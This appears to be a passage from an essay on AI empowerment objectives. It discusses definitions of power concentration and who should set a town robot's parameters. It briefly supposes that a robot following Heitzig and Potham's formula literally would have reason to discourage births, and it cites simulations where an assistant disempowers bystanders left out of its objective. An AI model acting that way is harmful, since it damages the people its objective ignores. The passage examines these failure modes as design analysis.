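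Small differences in wording change which cases count as extreme power concentration. The careers organization 80,000 Hours has its own profile of the problem, and *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* summarizes the risk as AI enabling a small group of humans to amass huge, unchecked power over everyone else. A junta that ruled without any checks for five years and then collapsed would fit that description, but not Stead and Hobbs's, which requires entrenchment.

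### Who should set the parameters

When a system acts on many people, somebody must decide whom its objective covers. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes simple simulations in which an assistant that learned to increase one user's empowerment could disempower a bystander whom the objective left out. Heitzig and Potham include everyone in the sum, but they warn that deciding who counts as human and handling questions about population will be difficult in large settings. Their formula assumes a fixed list of people. If the list could change, each new person would add a positive term to the sum and so lower P, which would give a robot that followed the formula literally a reason to discourage births.

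Residents could perhaps set some parameters themselves, since each knows best how much waiting bothers her (γₕ) and how strongly she prefers reliable options (ζ). But a lower γₕ or a higher ζ lowers her score, and the robot prioritizes people with low scores, so anyone who wanted more help would have a reason to exaggerate.

Each parameter that weighs people or periods against one another needs one value for everybody. The robot's developer could choose these values, as Heitzig and Potham did for their simulation, but the residents would then live with values they had no part in choosing. An anonymous panel of the kind Kim and colleagues propose for their index could at least include some residents, or the town could vote. Either a panel or a vote seems acceptable for γᵣ, which weighs present power against later power, although future residents would have no say.

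A vote on ξ is harder to justify because ξ limits what the majority may gain at one person's expense, so the majority would be setting its own limit. Constitutions often keep basic rights out of ordinary votes for this reason. The town would need to set ξ to 10 to ensure that no gain to the other 999 residents could justify taking one person's last choice. A worldwide system would need a ξ of about 33 to give each person the same protection against gains to everyone else alive.

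Such high values have a drawback. If one resident had 1 bit of power and the other 999 had 2 bits each, a robot with ξ at 10 would rather raise the one to 2 bits than give the others any increase, however large. Residents who agree on every fact about the town and that the robot should protect human power could still reasonably prefer different values of ξ between 1 and 10.

Towns that disagree could set ξ differently for their own robots, as long as each robot's actions affected only one town. But waste from the steel mill in Gary ended up in Chicago's water supply, so a robot running the mill would need one value of ξ for both cities.
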